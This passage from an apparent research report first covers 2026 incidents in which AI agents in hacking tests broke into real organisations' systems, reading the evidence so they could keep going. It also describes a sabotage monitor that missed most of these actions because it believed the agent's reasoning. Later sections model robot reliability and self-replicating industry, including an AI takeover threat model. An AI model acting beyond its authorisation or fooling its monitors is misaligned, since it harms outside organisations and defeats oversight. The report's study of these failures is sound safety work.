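| Google's Gemini, version not named | Entered the systems of three companies | Yes, all three times, according to Google |

Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours each, which is a long time for a model to stay mistaken about where it is. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they met was part of the exercise. But in September it said it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

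Anthropic changed its view after experiments in which it restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and altered the evidence the model saw. When the signs that the internet was real became clearer, the model mentioned possible harm more often but acted in much the same way. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they did.

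The internal model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it looks, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran that part of the test. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such an action only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so it is unclear how they would behave on the real internet.

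Anthropic also found that one of its own decisions had probably made things worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised accepting that some tasks are impossible. Employees found the other version much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. It now thinks leaving out the practice was a mistake. This is a small example of the pressure Branwen described, in which people prefer the agent that proceeds with the task.

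Google judged similar events less harshly. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) quotes Google's vice president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, as saying that the model "acted appropriately" because it stopped once it identified the companies as real. Outside observers called the break-ins a serious failure of containment. Anthropic's experience also suggests caution about Google's verdict, since a model that stops once may not stop if the test is repeated.

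### How often agents overstep

The UK AI Security Institute's tests provide one of the few clear rates. In 10 of the 122 runs of its challenge, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. That is 8%, with a margin of error from about 4% to 14%. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, so the rate depends heavily on which model is tested.

Other figures are hard to interpret. Anthropic first found six offending runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but in most of the 141,006 the model may never have faced both an open connection and a task it couldn't finish. At OpenAI, at most about 3.5% of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but 58% of those that used the message board did. Those agents influenced one another, so the 700 cases are not independent.

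Almost everything about these tests made trouble more likely, and the conditions were very different from those of a shop agent emailing a supplier. The developers had asked the models to hack and had switched off safeguards used in the public versions. Pinsent Masons notes that the UK institute deliberately gave its agents internet access but hadn't told them what they were forbidden to do there. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test.

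Safeguards can fail. Anthropic checked whether a monitor that looks for sabotage in its records would have caught Mythos 5, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The monitor, also an AI, had treated the model's written claim that everything was simulated as true. When Anthropic hid the model's reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about half of the actions.

The UK institute's results and the access that OpenAI gave to outside investigators are hard to reconcile with the idea, raised by some commentators, that the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. Wijk and colleagues read more than a thousand unredacted records, but their access was limited. They spent six days at OpenAI, had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and couldn't examine the later break-in to OpenAI's own cluster. OpenAI could also remove non-public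 information from their report, though they say they noted any important removals.

For most other incidents, the public has only the developer's own account. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called Meta's statement very brief and vague. Google learned of its case in late July but said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked about it in September. Even a company that searches carefully can miss an incident. Anthropic's first search missed the Opus 4.6 incident from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

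The victims are not a dependable source either. When Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had broken into, the first two it reached had not noticed.

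## What robots at work show about reliability and cost

Nearly all the robots in factories today repeat movements that engineers have programmed. Far fewer robots run on learned models, and most of those with published results still rely on people nearby or connected remotely.

### How many robots there are

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026). The federation counts any automatically controlled, reprogrammable arm that can move along at least three axes. Such an arm may weld the same seam thousands of times a day, and it can do this reliably because the factory delivers each part to the same position.

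Counts of humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, vary widely. For the first half of 2026, Hindustan Times (2026) reports the research firm Smart Analytics Global's estimate of 19,100 shipments, while Counterpoint Research (2026) puts the number above 22,000. A Chinese industry group claims more than 40,000 for China alone, according to World Journal's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量 研究報告：前5強都中企* (2026). The groups may be using different definitions, since some "humanoids" have wheels and some are the size of a child.

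ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports the newest figures, Counterpoint's count of more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year. The research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 shipped in all of 2025 (Fortune, 2026). These add up to about 51,000 humanoids, or 1% of the number of industrial robots.

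Most of them don't do factory work. By Counterpoint's count, over 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or the collection of training data, and about 19% to jobs such as guiding visitors. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, together roughly 4,000 robots. Factories install about 300,000 conventional robots in the same amount of time. Smart Analytics Global says that industrial and commercial uses make up more than 70% of shipments, but its commercial category could include robots rented out to dance at parties.

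A shipped robot may also sit idle. The founder of the robotics company LinkerBot estimated that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that only a few thousand were working. The estimate appears in Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment blog's account of the industry.

### Factories and warehouses

The best-known factory trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. Figure's humanoid, Figure 02, took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where conventional robots welded them. BMW Group says that over ten months the humanoid moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours and helped produce more than 30,000 cars.

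Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists the requirements for the robot's job. The robot had to load three parts in each 84-second cycle, with a tolerance of 5 millimetres. Figure wanted it to load all three correctly in more than 99% of cycles and to need no human intervention during a shift.

The totals imply an average of 72 parts an hour, or one load of three parts every 150 seconds. That is well below the rate the 84-second cycle allows, but the line may have stopped for other reasons, so the low average doesn't prove that the robot was too slow. At this average rate, a ten-hour shift has 240 loads, and a 99% success rate would leave two or three failed loads. To meet both targets, the robot would have had to detect and correct most of its mistakes.

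Assembly Magazine notes that Figure shared no data on how well its robots met the targets in the BMW trial, so the autonomous share of the work is unknown outside the companies. The trial does show that a humanoid could work regular shifts on a real production line. BMW had prepared the site by adding safety barriers and better 5G coverage, Market Business News reports, and it chose a part of the plant that was already highly automated.

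BMW was satisfied enough to continue. Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* describes a new job for the next model, Figure 03, which will take unsorted parts from containers and arrange them in the order the assembly line needs. This requires more judgement than loading the same three parts.

Agility Robotics' two-legged robot, Digit, has accumulated more than 65,000 operating hours, according to The Robot Report, about fifty times as many as Figure 02 at BMW. At a warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes, the plastic crates that hold goods.

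Agility reports an accuracy of about 98% at GXO "while on-task", which may exclude time when a robot is stopped or waiting for help. Nexithon Technologies points out that nobody publishes how many totes each robot moves in an hour, how much of the time it is available or how often a person has to step in. GXO's chief executive has said the company hasn't yet earned a return on its humanoids and expects that to take a couple of years. GXO still plans to use Digit at two more sites, so it evidently expects the robots to improve.

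A robot can be fast and dependable if the task is narrow enough. In an eight-hour trial, a factory robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error and cut the production cycle for a seat-belt part from 18 seconds to 12.9. Its true error rate could still be as high as 0.13%, or about three errors per shift, by the rule of thumb for runs without a failure.

### Pharmacies

In May 2026, a reporter from Understanding AI watched a robot made by the Chinese company Galbot work in a pharmaceutical warehouse. It took boxes off a shelf one at a time and dropped them into a chute for delivery workers. Each box took about 40 seconds, a rate of about 90 an hour. Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast.

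The robot did the picking itself, but Galbot had to retrain it for every new product. Success rates don't reflect this work because it happens before the robot's first attempt. The need for retraining also limits where such robots make commercial sense. Understanding AI argues that when a single task is valuable enough to justify so much preparation, companies have usually already automated it with conventional machines.

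Galbot's pharmacy project with the delivery company Meituan has since moved from a trial to daily operation, according to ITHome. Shops are a demanding test because their stock changes often and customers expect service at all hours. Galbot has also tested robots on the production lines of the battery maker CATL. Counterpoint describes that test as successful but gives no success rate or running time.

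### A household robot with a person on call

The start-up 1X sells a home humanoid called NEO for $20,000 or $499 a month. The robot can do basic chores alone. For anything else, buyers can book an "expert", a 1X employee in the United States who sees through the robot's cameras and moves it with a virtual-reality headset.

SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early press test in which a person controlled NEO's every movement. The robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. The test shows that the robot's body was slow and unsteady even with a person operating it, though the controls may have been partly responsible. It doesn't measure how well NEO works autonomously.

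Notebookcheck reports that 1X has not specified which functions will work without help at launch. In April, 1X (2026) announced that its factory could build 10,000 robots a year and that the first ones would go to its laboratory and to internal home tests. The company planned to start delivering to customers in 2026.

If a remote expert costs $25 an hour and controls one robot at a time, the whole $499 monthly fee would pay for about 20 hours of help, or 40 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot. The business therefore depends on customers needing less help as the robots learn, and 1X trains the robots on the expert sessions to reduce that need.

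The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) takes a similar approach in factories. A person controls its new robot, AIR, from the first shift, and the company expects that the robot will typically take over within a month. The operator then stays available for unfamiliar situations. An earlier two-armed machine from the company was 98% reliable in a cable-handling test, and the customer had asked for 90%. Some customers will accept a robot that fails once in fifty attempts if someone is there to deal with the failure.

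### What 99% means in a working day

If a robot performs *n* operations a day and succeeds with probability *p* each time, the expected number of failures is

*n* × (1 − *p*)

A robot that performs 500 operations in an eight-hour shift with a 99% success rate fails five times, or about once every hour and a half. If each failure takes a person ten minutes to fix, the robot needs 50 minutes of help per shift. One full-time attendant could look after at most nine such robots, assuming no two ever need help at once.

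| Success rate | Failures per day | Chance of a day with no failure | Robots per attendant, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 10 | 0.004% | 4 |
| 99% | 5 | 0.7% | 9 |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 61% | 96 |
| 99.99% | 0.05 | 95% | 960 |

Raising a robot's success rate from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small improvement in a demonstration, but it cuts the need for attendants by a factor of ten. In practice, failures also come in clusters. A new type of packaging might make every robot in a warehouse fail on the same morning, and the attendant can help only one at a time.

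Without people, robots would have to fix one another's failures. Suppose 1,000 robots each perform 500 operations a day at 99.9% reliability, and other robots can fix 99% of the resulting failures. That would leave five unfixed failures a day. If each one permanently disabled a robot, half the fleet would stop working in about four and a half months. To keep operating, the fleet would need better repairs or a fast enough supply of replacements that it built itself.

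### Wear, batteries and safety

A robot can perform a task perfectly and then break. For hardware, the useful measure is the share of time in which the machine is available:

availability = time between breakdowns / (time between breakdowns + repair time)

A robot that runs for 200 hours between breakdowns and then loses 16 working hours to a repair is available 93% of the time. That may be acceptable for one machine with a spare, but 1,000 such robots working eight hours a day would need 40 repairs every day, and the parts and mechanics to do them.

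Hands and arms wear out first because they pack many small moving parts into little space. The forearm was Figure 02's most common point of hardware failure at BMW. In the next model, Figure removed the forearm circuit board that passed signals between the main computer and the wrist, along with the cables that bent with the wrist.

Tesla has the same difficulty with its humanoid, Optimus. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company still had to improve the hands, the custom gears and the AI. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said the robot must not wear out after a month of use. Its fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but able to withstand constant rubbing, and unlike human skin they don't heal.

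Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends, Hindustan Times reports. A wire that bends once every five seconds would reach that number after about 28,000 hours, or nearly five years at 16 hours a day. A one-hour demonstration would bend the same wire 720 times, which is almost no evidence of how long the wire will last.

Battery size is a compromise, because a larger battery lets a robot work longer but adds weight, which drains the battery faster. NEO runs for four hours on a charge, according to Merritt (2025). Agility lists an operating time of 16 hours for Digit.

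Strength also involves a compromise, because a robot that can lift heavy parts can injure someone. This is why industrial robots usually work behind fences. AIR's motors sit in its torso and pull on tendons, so its arms are light and give way on contact. It also has wheels, which are more stable than legs on a flat factory floor. A legged robot can't simply cut the power to its motors in an emergency, because it might fall on someone nearby.

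### Cheaper bodies and the cost of an hour's work

Robot bodies have become much cheaper. The average price of a humanoid from Unitree, one of the two largest makers, fell 72% in two years, or 47% a year, from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000) in 2025. Part of the drop may reflect a change in what Unitree sells, because its small G1 now accounts for most of its humanoid shipments.

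Prices for similar machines have fallen more slowly over the long term. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, told Hindustan Times that the equivalent of a humanoid that cost about $1 million in the mid-2000s now costs around $50,000. Over twenty years, that is a fall of 14% a year. Better electric motors from the drone industry and better batteries from electric cars have helped. Not everyone can buy at these prices, because the United States has banned imports of Chinese humanoids.

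For a working robot, the purchase price may matter less than how long the body lasts. If a robot costs *P*, works for *L* hours before it wears out, needs help and repairs costing *c* per hour, and takes *s* times as long as a person, then replacing one hour of human work costs

*s* × (*P*/*L* + *c*)

If a $23,000 robot takes three times as long as a person and performs 500 operations in an eight-hour shift at 99% reliability, it fails about five times a shift. An attendant paid $25 an hour to deal with those failures adds about $2.60 to each robot hour. Replacing an hour of human work then costs about $16 if the robot lasts 8,000 hours, or two years of double shifts, and about $150 if it wears out after a month of 16-hour days. The attendant accounts for about $8 of the cost in both cases. These estimates leave out electricity, spare parts and the cost of teaching the robot its job.

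Actual prices are higher. Agility's management has described a scenario in which each robot brings in about $500,000 over five years. At 4,000 hours a year, that is $25 an hour, which is competitive with the cost of an American warehouse worker only if the robot works about as fast. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, charges $60 an hour to clean homes with a humanoid.

Even a self-directed AI that could afford these prices would need spare parts and someone or something to install them.

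### What self-driving cars suggest

Self-driving cars are the closest precedent for a machine that worked in demonstrations long before it worked at scale. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway outside Munich. In 2007 a race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, convinced many people that such cars were practical. In 2012 Brooks rode safely along a highway and back in a forerunner of Waymo's cars.

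Waymo served five major American cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, and Brooks expects it to. In 2017 Christiano expected driverless taxis in 10 to 20 American cities by mid-2023, so his forecast looks about three and a half years too early. Waymo has permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, but in May 2026 it withdrew its cars from freeways after several safety incidents.

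The cars also have human help. Customer-service agents talk to passengers, and remote workers can tell a car what to do, such as ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers shut doors that passengers have left open. The remote workers don't steer, so the cars are far more autonomous than a teleoperated robot, but the service couldn't run without all these people.

Brooks argues that people confuse several time scales. A research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to produce solid laboratory demonstrations. Software then often needs another twenty years to spread widely, and hardware takes longer because companies have to build supply chains, maintenance and customer support. Technologies that reshaped whole economies did so after more than fifty years of large-scale use. If household robots in 2026 are where self-driving cars were in 2012, a similar path would put them in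 regular service in ten cities around 2040.

Those who expect robots to spread faster reply that learned skills now transfer between machines. When one robot learns a task, its developer can copy the skill to thousands of others, and a model with broad training needs less preparation for each new job. BMW found that movements trained in the laboratory became stable in the factory sooner than it had expected. Helix 2.5 did chores in homes it had never seen, and GPT-6 Astra can control a robot arm although it wasn't designed for one.

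The ability to copy software between robots isn't enough to support this argument, because Waymo's cars have always been able to share software and still took years to spread from city to city. The transfer of skills to different tasks, places and bodies could be new, but the evidence for it is mixed. Galbot's robot needed training for each new box, and Helix 2.5 still failed in nearly half of its trials. Skill transfer also doesn't repair mechanical wear.

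Robots have an advantage over cars because many of their mistakes do little harm. A warehouse robot that mishandles 2% of its totes can start work behind a barrier and improve there, while serious errors on 2% of trips would keep a car off public roads. Brooks's own businesses show how quickly simple robots can spread when their failures do little harm. One of them has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. Another, Robust AI, runs mobile robots in warehouses and factories across North America with no remote operators, and workers can grab a robot and redirect it by hand.

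Both companies gave their robots a narrow job. The reply to Brooks would be much stronger if general-purpose robots needed less preparation with each new job. Embodied AI's robot typically needs about a month of human control before it can do a task itself. If later robots needed a day of human control for an unrelated task in another factory, and then ran for months with few interventions, the history of self-driving cars would be a poor guide to how fast robots will spread.

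## Models of how fast robots could build more robots

Today's robots depend on people to mine their materials, make their parts, supply their power and repair them. If robots could do all of this themselves, they could multiply without waiting for human workers. Economic models estimate how fast this might happen. These models assume that machines can already do the necessary work, so they are not evidence that machines will become able to do it.

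### What the machines would have to keep running

The self-sufficient AI population that Cotra describes would have to run and repair its own data centres, power stations, power lines, chip plants, mines and robots. Planned Obsolescence also says the AIs might have to protect themselves against geomagnetic storms, which can knock out power grids. To keep growing after the best materials ran out, they would have to discover new science and invent new technology.

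Cotra also suggests weaker milestones, such as the number of people a given AI population still needs. In Cotra and Lee, she guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions. She would like researchers to map every step of AI production, count the people it depends on and track that number over time. It also matters whether those people need expertise or could simply follow an AI's directions. If a few hundred people were enough, an AI trying to take over would have to recruit or coerce only that many.

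The total human work that AIs need could rise even as automation advances, because the AI industry is expanding. If the AI population grew tenfold while each AI came to need half as much human work, the total would grow fivefold. The number of people needed per AI is therefore a better measure of progress, although an AI population is self-sufficient only when the total reaches zero.

Cotra expects AIs to take over AI research before they take over the physical production of AI. According to Planned Obsolescence, AIs produced by automated research could probably learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Self-sufficiency would then mainly require building enough robots and putting AIs to work in enough places.

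### Directing people before replacing them

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates how long that might take. An industrial explosion is a period of accelerating growth in which machines build more and better machines. Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages:

1. AIs direct human workers.
2. Robots replace those workers and build more robots.
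3. Machines on a molecular scale do the building.

In the first stage, workers wear cameras and microphones, and an AI gives each of them advice as they work. It also uses the recordings to improve whole factories and to coordinate large projects. This stage needs no advance in robotics, so it could begin first. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
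|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The very best workers in a job produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | Leading firms are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | People whose office jobs AI has taken move to physical work |

The factors multiply to 12, which the note rounds to 10. The gain happens only once, because people can work only so efficiently.

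Commenters on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the first factor in *The Industrial Explosion* assumes a normal distribution of ability, so the estimate is too low if a few workers are many times better than the rest. The total may also be too high, because a steelworks with twice as many workers and the same furnaces can't produce twice as much steel. In a later calculation, Davidson and Hadshar allow only a factor of 2 to 4 for better workers and management combined, because new factories are hard to build quickly. With a combined factor of 3, and a workforce 1.5 times as large instead of twice as large, output would rise by a factor of 4.5.

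### How soon a robot could pay for another

In the second stage, the important number is the robot doubling time, the time a stock of robots and its factories would need to double. The most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years. Davidson and Hadshar ask how long a doubling would take with today's physical technology and unlimited cheap AI labour to control it.

Forethought's preferred method compares what factories produce with what they contain. In 2022 American manufacturing produced about 48 cents of value for every dollar of its buildings and machines. If all of that value were new buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Slow construction and the cost of labour would lengthen the doubling time, but running factories day and night would shorten it, and better management by AIs might cut it by a factor of two to four. Forethought estimates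 a doubling time of about a year or less.

The other method estimates how long a robot would take to earn back its purchase price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and is twice as productive per hour would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

That figure leaves out the cost of new factories. A robot's price today includes only a small share of its factory's cost, because the factory lasts for years. If the stock of robots grew quickly, producers would have to recover that cost almost at once. If they now recover it over ten years, a one-year doubling time makes that part of a robot's cost ten times as high. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then halve it because AI would replace expensive human planning and management.

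The second method depends heavily on how fast the robot works and how long it lasts. In many recent tests, robots took at least three times as long as people. A robot that worked around the clock at a third of human speed would do one person's work and earn $40,000 a year, so it would need two and a half years to earn $100,000. If it wore out after 8,000 hours, or about eleven months, it would have earned only about $36,500, and the stock of robots would shrink.

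Davidson and Hadshar call their estimates rough, and their conclusions range from "a year or less" to "a few years". They note that the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high. People built those products, so the examples show how fast industry can expand with human labor but don't establish how fast machines could expand it alone.

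### From 100,000 robots to a billion

Going from 100,000 capable robots to a billion is a 10,000-fold increase. Since log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3, it takes a little over 13 doublings:

| Doubling time | Time to reach one billion |
|---|---|
| 6 years, as in the latest doubling | 80 years |
| 2 years | 27 years |
| 1 year | 13 years |
| 3 months | 3.3 years |

These models start from the point when robots can do every job involved in making more robots. The roughly 51,000 humanoids shipped from the start of 2025 to September 2026 can't do all of these jobs.

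The doubling time would probably shorten as the number of robots grew, because manufacturers learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. If a robot takes half as much work to build, the same robots can build twice as many in the same time. Forethought cites studies of how many times production has to double before costs halve. The number is about three for the economy as a whole, between one and ten for chemicals and only 0.2 for computer chips. Davidson and Hadshar expect between one and five for robots.

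If the first doubling takes *T* years and the doubling time halves after every *k* doublings, then *n* doublings take

*T* × (1 − 2^(−*n*/*k*)) / (1 − 2^(−1/*k*))

If the first doubling takes one year, reaching a billion robots takes 2 years when *k* is 1, 4.6 years when it is 3 and 6.5 years when it is 5, compared with 13 years without learning.

The formula can't hold forever, because with *k* = 3 any number of doublings would take at most 4.8 years in total, and the number of robots would become infinite. Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to set the limit. Five percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 100 trillion robots if each used as little energy as a human body.

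For the third stage, the note uses biology to estimate the greatest possible speed. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. The note calls a doubling time of days or weeks an upper bound on the speed, but Davidson later agreed that this bound could be too high or too low. Engineers might design machines that reproduce faster than animals do, but the machines would also need abilities that fruit flies lack, such as following instructions and building power stations, and this could slow their reproduction.

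A three-month doubling time is hard to reconcile with today's solar power. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* cited studies in which a solar panel took one to four years to generate the energy needed to make another. Another reader replied that physics allows faster doubling, since duckweed, a small water plant, can double within days using sunlight. That is a good argument about the distant limits of technology, but the first billion robots would probably need power stations much like today's.

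### An estimate from industrial records

The payback method values a robot's work at today's wages, which could change enormously once robots are plentiful. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, instead looks at what industries physically need from one another. Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. Other tables record each industry's buildings and equipment.

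An imaginary economy with only two industries shows how the calculation works. It makes steel and machines, and its robots count as machines.

- Producing $1 of machines a year takes $0.50 of steel and a stock of $1 of machines.
- Producing $1 of steel a year takes a stock of $2 of machines.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Suppose this economy has $200 of machines, half of them in machine shops and half in steelworks. The steelworks make $50 of steel a year, exactly what the shops need to build $100 of machines. Of these, $20 replace worn-out machines and $80 add to the stock, which therefore grows at a rate of 40% a year. If new machines start work at once, the stock doubles in (ln 2)/0.4 ≈ 1.7 years.

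Now suppose $150 of the machines are in steelworks and $50 are in machine shops. The shops can build $50 of machines a year, so growth falls to 15% and two-thirds of the steel goes unused. Fast growth therefore requires the right mix of industries. The slowest input also limits growth. If making steel took twice as much machinery, growth would be only 23% a year even with the best mix, and doubling would take three years.

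Binder does the same for 398 industries by finding the mix with the highest growth rate *g* that satisfies

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists the output of every industry. *Ax* is the output that other industries use up, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment and *gBx* is new equipment. Nothing is left over for people to consume. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) then adds real-world complications one by one, with these doubling times in years:

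| What the model includes | Plants run as they are today | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Plus delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Plus consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The cost of the robots has surprisingly little effect on the doubling time. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees by working around the clock. Robot manufacturing is then only 1.4% of the economy's output, compared with about 20% for construction and 17% for machinery. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time with plants running day and night rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years. A robot that cost $90,000 and worked at a third of human speed would fall within that tenfold range, as long as it lasted.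 The estimate therefore still roughly holds if robots are slow or expensive, but it depends on their being able to do the work.

Consumption makes a bigger difference, since Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Davidson has said that Forethought's estimate implicitly assumes that no output is consumed, and that its doublings would take five times as long if 80% were. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder expects competition to keep investment high, because after about two years a country that reinvested everything would produce twice as much as an initially equal rival that reinvested half. The faster estimates apply better to an AI population without humans, which would have no consumers to supply, than to an economy that people still controlled.

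### Starting from today's economy

The yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has the best mix of industries. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from the actual American economy, which produces many consumer goods and services and relatively few machines. Binder measures the economy's overall size by its energy production, because everything depends on energy and its production is slow to expand. If half of output is invested and new equipment takes half a year to become useful, energy production first doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later.

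The number of robots grows much faster at first than later. In Binder's model with plants running day and night, it exceeds 20 million after about four years. If the number started at 100,000, it would have doubled about every six months. This early growth can be faster than robots could achieve by copying themselves, because existing factories also build them. Later, the rest of the economy limits growth. A billion robots drawing one kilowatt each would need the output of a thousand large power stations, which people or robots would have to build.

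The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much faster production could grow if companies redesigned it for robots. They could leave out offices and drivers' cabs, and build cheap machines that wear out sooner. They could also return to older methods. A steel mill in 1947 used more workers and less machinery for each tonne of steel than a modern one, which would be an advantage if labour were almost free. Binder's central estimate with these changes is a doubling time of four to eight months.

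That estimate is less reliable than the yearly one. Its fastest doubling time, close to four months, depends partly on how far machinery and buildings could be slimmed down. Claude set the limits on this using engineering judgement about each type of equipment, without measurements.

### Jobs that only people can do

Both models assume full automation from the start, but an economy can automate almost everything and still depend on a few human jobs. The economists Jones and Tonetti model production as a chain with weak links. Every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if machines perform an infinite amount of some tasks.

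Binder replies that people freed from automated work can move to the remaining jobs. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. That would take a little over four years at one doubling a year, and Binder expects AIs to have learned the last tasks by then.

The reply works if almost anyone can do the remaining jobs, but less well if those jobs require years of training or a person at one particular mine. It also doesn't show that machines would be self-sufficient, because an economy that needs people for one task in twenty would stop without them. Growth could therefore be explosive long before machines were self-sufficient.

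Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence about how likely it is. Binder's position is similar. He argues that forecasts of slow growth are really forecasts that full automation won't happen, and accepts that they may be right. The disagreement is then about the earlier steps, those leading to full automation, and input-output tables provide no information about them.

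### Chip plants and mines

A second objection is that some facilities take years to build. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* cited averages for a new mine of more than ten years for exploration and feasibility studies, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction. Davidson replied that the economy could still double every year if mines took three years to build, because companies could build enough of them in each three-year period to multiply output by eight.

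Binder's third part contains a formula that makes this precise for an economy with one industry. If the growth rate without delays is *k* and every investment takes *L* years to become useful, the actual rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *k* e^(−*gL*)

With *k* = 0.8, long delays slow growth considerably but don't stop it. The economy doubles in about ten months with no delay, 1.4 years with a one-year delay, 2.2 years with a three-year delay and 4.3 years with a ten-year delay.

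The formula describes an economy that has been growing for years and always has new mines about to open. At the beginning, hardly any mines would be under construction on the necessary scale, so production would have to rely on existing mines until the first new ones opened. Companies would also have to start digging years before they needed the ore, based on a forecast that robots would multiply.

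Chip plants may be a harder case. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought doubling the production of advanced chips might be the main obstacle. Binder answered that chips account for a small share of the equipment the economy needs, so extra investment could make up for long building times. He also said he hadn't studied the matter in detail, and that his figures might not show a problem within a broader industry. Chips could still be an obstacle despite their small share of total cost if only a few companies can make an essential machine.

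The share would not stay small if AI needed much more computing power than Binder assumes. He assumes that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, based on an estimate by Carlsmith whose plausible range covers a factor of 10,000. At that level, one $425,000 server replaces about 130 workers. If AI needed a thousand times as much computing power, replacing one worker would take about $3.3 million of computing equipment. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain does at least 100,000 times as much computation as Binder assumes. Binder accepts that a thousandfold higher cost could slow growth greatly, but he expects the slowdown to be brief because the cost of running AI is falling quickly.

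Chip plants also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the industry vanished, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants. Cotra expects that companies will already have trained AIs in much of this knowledge, because automating the work would be profitable. She thinks capable AIs could learn the rest through trial and error.

### Regulation and local opposition

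Binder's third part assumes AI eliminates the time companies spend on permits and other regulatory steps. But better engineering can't make a planning authority approve a power station or neighbours accept a mine.

Delays alone would not change the result much. In the first part of Binder's analysis, even if buildings took an average of two years to become useful, the economy could double in about a year and a half with plants running day and night. However, the model does not account for bans on building factories. Binder argues that if one American state or country forbids the robots, another will welcome them and become far richer. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production, so governments would be strongly tempted to allow the robots.

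This argument is more convincing for factories than for mines, which have to be where the ore is. A region that controls a scarce mineral could slow growth elsewhere by refusing to mine it. Planned Obsolescence makes a narrower argument, that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years. Cotra's reasons are that the industry is lightly regulated and quick to adopt technology, and that AI companies could take over slower parts of their supply chain. A chip designer would be easier to take over than a public electricity grid.

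### Running short of materials

Oil is the first material likely to run short. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Switching to nuclear power or to solar panels with batteries would raise the doubling time, not counting construction delays, from about 0.9 years to about 1.4 or 1.5. The solar figure is too optimistic because it includes only four hours of battery storage. Binder has agreed that four hours isn't enough.

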